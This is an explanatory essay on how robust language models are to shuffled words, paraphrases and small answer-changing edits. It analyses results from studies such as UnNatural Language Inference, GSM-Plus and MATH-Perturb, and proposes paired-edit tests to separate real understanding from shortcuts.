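Before chat models, researchers had found that classifiers often kept their answers when the words of a sentence were shuffled. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested this on pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers shuffled the words of each pair in up to 100 random ways, leaving no word in its original position. The model RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one shuffled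 version for 98.7% of the pairs in one dataset. Its accuracy on the original pairs was 90.6%.

The 98.7% sounds more damning than it is. A program that guessed at random among the three labels would get at least one of 100 versions right with a probability of

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{100} \approx 1$$

so this number alone can't separate a model that ignores word order from one that is guessing. Sinha and colleagues do report that the models' outputs were significantly different from guessing. They also point out that a model that found scrambled sentences meaningless should label every pair "neither", and the models didn't do that.

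In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took only examples that BERT and two related models had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of each label, and shuffled the words of one sentence. Their measure is easier to interpret because accuracy starts at 100% and guessing would give 50%. In a separate test, they swapped only two nouns.

| Task | Still correct after shuffling | Original label kept after a noun swap |
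|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Are these two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is this review positive or negative? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does this text answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

Only the grammar task required the words to be in order. On the other five tasks, the models kept between 76% and 89% of their correct answers when the words were shuffled.

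The noun swaps are closer to a test of sensitivity, because they often change the meaning but leave a sentence that still looks normal. One swap produced "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" A model that labels this a duplicate of a sensible question about smoking and cancer has missed the change in meaning. But a high figure in the last column isn't necessarily a failure. Swapping two nouns in a film review rarely changes whether the review is favourable, so 97.8% may be right for that task. Half of the question pairs also weren't duplicates to begin with, and most of those would still not be duplicates after a swap.

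Evidence on later models is mixed. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) gave large language models a question together with the facts needed to answer it, and found that shuffling the words of the facts had little effect. *Word Order's Impacts* (2024) tested ChatGPT on four datasets and found that the decline from the best result to the worst ranged from 13% on one to 97% on another. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled a model's written reasoning instead of the question. Models reading the shuffled text still got 62% to 90% of a set of competition maths problems right, but at most 3% when random words replaced the original ones. A model may need little more than the right words to read an answer out of a finished argument, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of shuffling questions.

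A large model might ignore word order, or it might restore the order internally before it answers, as *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* acknowledges. In either case, scrambling the words would leave the score unchanged, though restoring the order takes considerable skill. Some evidence suggests that models at least register the order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similar the internal representations of different models are. The similarity fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 when one model of a pair received a paraphrase instead of the original sentence, but it fell to 0.22 when that model received the original words in scrambled order. In the first layer, scrambling made almost no difference.

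Sentences that still make sense when two words are swapped avoid the ambiguity. "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse" contain the same words, and both are grammatical, so the model has no scrambled text to repair. If it answers "Who was thanked?" correctly for both, it has used the word order.

### Rewordings that keep the answer

Scrambled text is hard for people too. A fluent paraphrase isn't, so it is fairer to expect a model to cope with one. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark, and people then checked and corrected them for meaning and fluency. Seven models answered all eleven versions. GPT-4 Turbo acted as the judge and estimated the probability that each answer was better than one of its own. For every request, the researchers noted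 the best and the worst of the eleven scores, and then averaged these over all requests. Four of the models did as follows:

| Model | Original wording | Average of all versions | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 21.8% | 4.2% | 45.3% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |

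Llama-2-70B would seem slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo if it were tested only on the best wording of each question, and very weak if it were tested only on the worst.

Some of this gap comes from comparing the best and worst of eleven scores. Eleven random draws from a normal distribution span about 3.2 standard deviations on average, and the gaps in this study are 2.7 to 2.9 times the reported standard deviations. More paraphrases would widen the gap even if the model stayed the same. Having the model answer the original request eleven times, and the judge score each answer, would show how much of the spread occurs without any change in wording.

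The researchers also asked whether the same paraphrases are bad for every model. They measured agreement between the models' rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. They found 0.55 for the two Gemma models, 0.44 for the three Llama models and 0.24 for all seven, and concluded that models from one family agree moderately and models in general agree weakly. But *W* depends on the number of models. With *m* unrelated rankings it averages 1/*m*, which is already 0.5 for two models. The average correlation between pairs of rankings corrects for this:

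$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

Agreement is very low even within a family, at 0.10 for the Gemma models and 0.16 for the Llama models, and it is 0.11 across all seven models. A paraphrase that was simply unclear should have lowered the performance of all the models. Either each model is sensitive to different paraphrases, or much of the ranking is noise.

Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing also changed many of the newer models' individual answers, even where average accuracy stayed the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changed only the names or the phrasing of numbers in school maths problems, and some answers still flipped, though it tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely lowered the performance of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model.

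#### When the paraphrase is easier than the original

A small loss after paraphrasing can mean that the model copes well with new wording or that the new wording is easier. Models write most of the paraphrases in these studies, and they tend to tidy up clumsy questions. They may correct the grammar, replace an unusual phrase with a common one, or spell out something the original only implied. Romanou and colleagues suspected this of their own paraphrases, and add that models may also favour text written by a model. If unfamiliar wording lowers a model's score by three points and tidier language raises it by three, the researcher sees no effect.

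Human editing probably helps. In the study by Cao and colleagues, five of the seven models scored lower on average across all versions than on the original wording, so the corrected paraphrases don't seem to have made the requests easier overall.

Researchers could also get a better baseline by having a model tidy each question and then paraphrase the tidy version. Because the same model would write both texts, a difference in score between them would be more likely to come from the rewording. Paraphrases written by people would show whether the result holds for the way users phrase questions.

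### Edits that change the answer

Even well-controlled paraphrases test only whether a model's answer stays the same, so the longest-option program passes every one. A test can catch that program only if the correct answer changes. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed a systematic way to write such tests, called contrast sets. A contrast set consists of a test item and a few variants, which people write by making small edits that typically change the correct answer. For example, "A gripping film with a weak ending" might become "A tedious film with a weak ending". The variants are meant to show where a model switches from one answer to the other, and whether it switches in the right place.

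The older Winograd format uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or so and share the same two options, but have different correct answers. Balepur and colleagues recommend it as a protection against answering from the options alone, since a program that sees only the options has to give the same answer both times and will get one of the two wrong.

Mathematics suits such tests because changing a number usually changes the answer, and the new answer is easy to calculate. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned the school problems of GSM8K into templates and filled in different details. According to Kodavali and Singh, its main finding was that performance fell when the numerical values changed. GSM-Plus also added operations, removed information, reversed problems and inserted distractions. According to the passages quoted in *PAPER2LLM++* (2026), GSM-Plus tested 25 models and found gaps of up to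 20% between accuracy on the original problems and accuracy on the variants. Adding an operation lowered the accuracy of most models by more than 40%, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as exceptions.

An extra operation also gives a model one more chance to make a mistake, but that hardly explains so large a loss. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, will solve 81% of four-step problems and 77% of five-step problems. Most of the models must have had other trouble with the longer problems, such as leaving out a step.

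#### MATH-Perturb

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models switch methods when a small change to a familiar problem requires it. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two variants of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions, changing as little of the text as possible. The simple variant has a new answer but can be solved by the same method, which no longer works on the hard variant. A second annotator checked each variant, and the researchers reviewed every problem on which the model o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key, so wrong keys are unlikely to explain the results.

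| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

(The abstract gives a drop of 16.49% for o1-mini. That is the difference in points between the simple and the hard variants; from the original problems the drop is 15.8 points.)

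o1-mini and o1-preview lost no accuracy on the simple variants. Every answer in these variants is new, so a model that had only memorised the original answers would fail nearly all of them. Memorised answers alone therefore can't explain the top scores. Memorisation does show up in MetaMath-13B's results. Its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the MATH training set, but rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%, on problems from the test set.

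All 18 models did worse on the hard variants than on the originals, by 5 to 32 points. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three sat in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the answer to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes listed the new conditions correctly but then reduced them to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. In 20 attempts it was right half of the time, and the researchers attributed 30% of its mistakes to this confusion with the original.

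Huang and colleagues also read 20 errors from each of two models, all on hard variants of problems that the model could solve in an easier version. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorised methods. For o1-mini, that share corresponds to roughly 8% of all the problems. They expect memorisation to become more prominent as models improve and make fewer mistakes of other kinds, but a difference of three errors is too small to support a trend.

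The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show what newer models can do, though the test design is less dated.

### Pairing the two kinds of edit

Neither edits that keep the correct answer nor edits that change it are enough by themselves. A program that always picks the longest option passes every edit that keeps the answer. When an edit changes the answer to a question with two options, a model that switches its answer whenever the text looks odd will always be right.

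A paired test gives each question one edit of each kind and makes them equally small. "Which is the largest planet in the solar system?" can become "Which is the biggest planet…" or "Which is the smallest planet…". Each version replaces one common word. If a model answered "Jupiter" to the original, there are four possible outcomes:

| After "biggest" | After "smallest" | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
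| Jupiter | Mercury | The model used the changed word and knew both facts. |
| Jupiter | a wrong answer | If the wrong answer is "Jupiter", the model probably relied on the options, the other words or memory. Otherwise it may not know the new fact. |
| a wrong answer | Mercury | The model used the question but was thrown by the new wording, or was close to guessing. |
| a wrong answer | a wrong answer | The original right answer may have been luck, or small changes of any kind upset the model. |

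The score is the share of questions answered correctly in both versions. A deterministic program given only the options scores zero, because the two versions have the same options but different correct answers. Random guessing among four options gets both versions right one time in sixteen.

Suppose two models both keep 90% of their answers after an edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. After an edit that changes the correct answer, one model gives the new answer 85% of the time and the other 30%. Both would score as equally robust on a test of invariance, although the second model mostly can't have been using the words that determine the answer.

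The two edits need to match in word frequency and token count as well as in number of words. If "smallest" were a rare word or split into several tokens, a model might fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the meaning changed. Each version should also run several times, so that a random change in the answer doesn't move a question from one row to another. The edit should target whatever the researcher wants to test. A model that ignores word order can still pass the planet pair, because "largest" and "smallest" are different words. It would fail a pair based on "The nurse thanked the doctor", where swapping the nurse and the doctor changes the answer and "The doctor was thanked by the nurse" keeps it.

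Huang and colleagues' problems come close to this design, but both variants of each original problem have a different answer from the original. The design would be complete if it also included a reworded version of each original with the same answer.

### Objections

The changed question may be harder, as the hard variants in *MATH-Perturb* certainly are. Annotators were instructed to write problems that need harder skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the variants are more complex to solve. The fall from 94% to 78% therefore combines the effects of greater difficulty and overlooked edits. The scores alone can't separate these, but the wrong answers can help. A model that has overlooked the edit will give the answer to the original question, as Claude did with 1/12, while a model that finds the problem too hard will make varied mistakes. In a multiple-choice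 test with four options, a third of random errors would land on the old answer, so a much higher share points to overlooked edits. Having people solve both versions would show whether the difficulty differs. Testers can also often choose pairs that are about equally hard, such as asking which month has the fewest days and which has the most.

Changing the numbers in a question can cause arithmetic errors. Multiplying 17 by 13 is harder than multiplying 12 by 10, so a model that interprets the problem correctly may still get it wrong. Letting models use a calculator would remove most of these errors, but Huang and colleagues allowed no tools because a short program can solve many of their problems by trying every possibility. Another way to limit these errors is to keep the numbers and change how they relate. If Anna has 12 apples and Ben has 4 more, Ben has 16. Replacing "more" with "fewer"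 changes the answer to 8. The arithmetic is no harder, so a model that still answers 16 has failed to account for the changed word.

The last objection is harder to answer, because a paired test only observes behaviour. Passing it rules out particular shortcuts, such as answering from the options or reciting a single stored answer, but a model could have learned both versions of the planet question separately, or have a rule that links "smallest" with "Mercury" whenever planets come up. Huang and colleagues note that models can handle many variants of a problem with a collection of such rules. Fresh pairs, written after a model's training ended and spread over many topics, make stored answers less likely and mean that any such rules would have to handle more cases. At some point, a set of rules that always responds correctly to a changed question becomes difficult to distinguish from understanding,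 and whether any difference remains depends on how "understanding" is defined.
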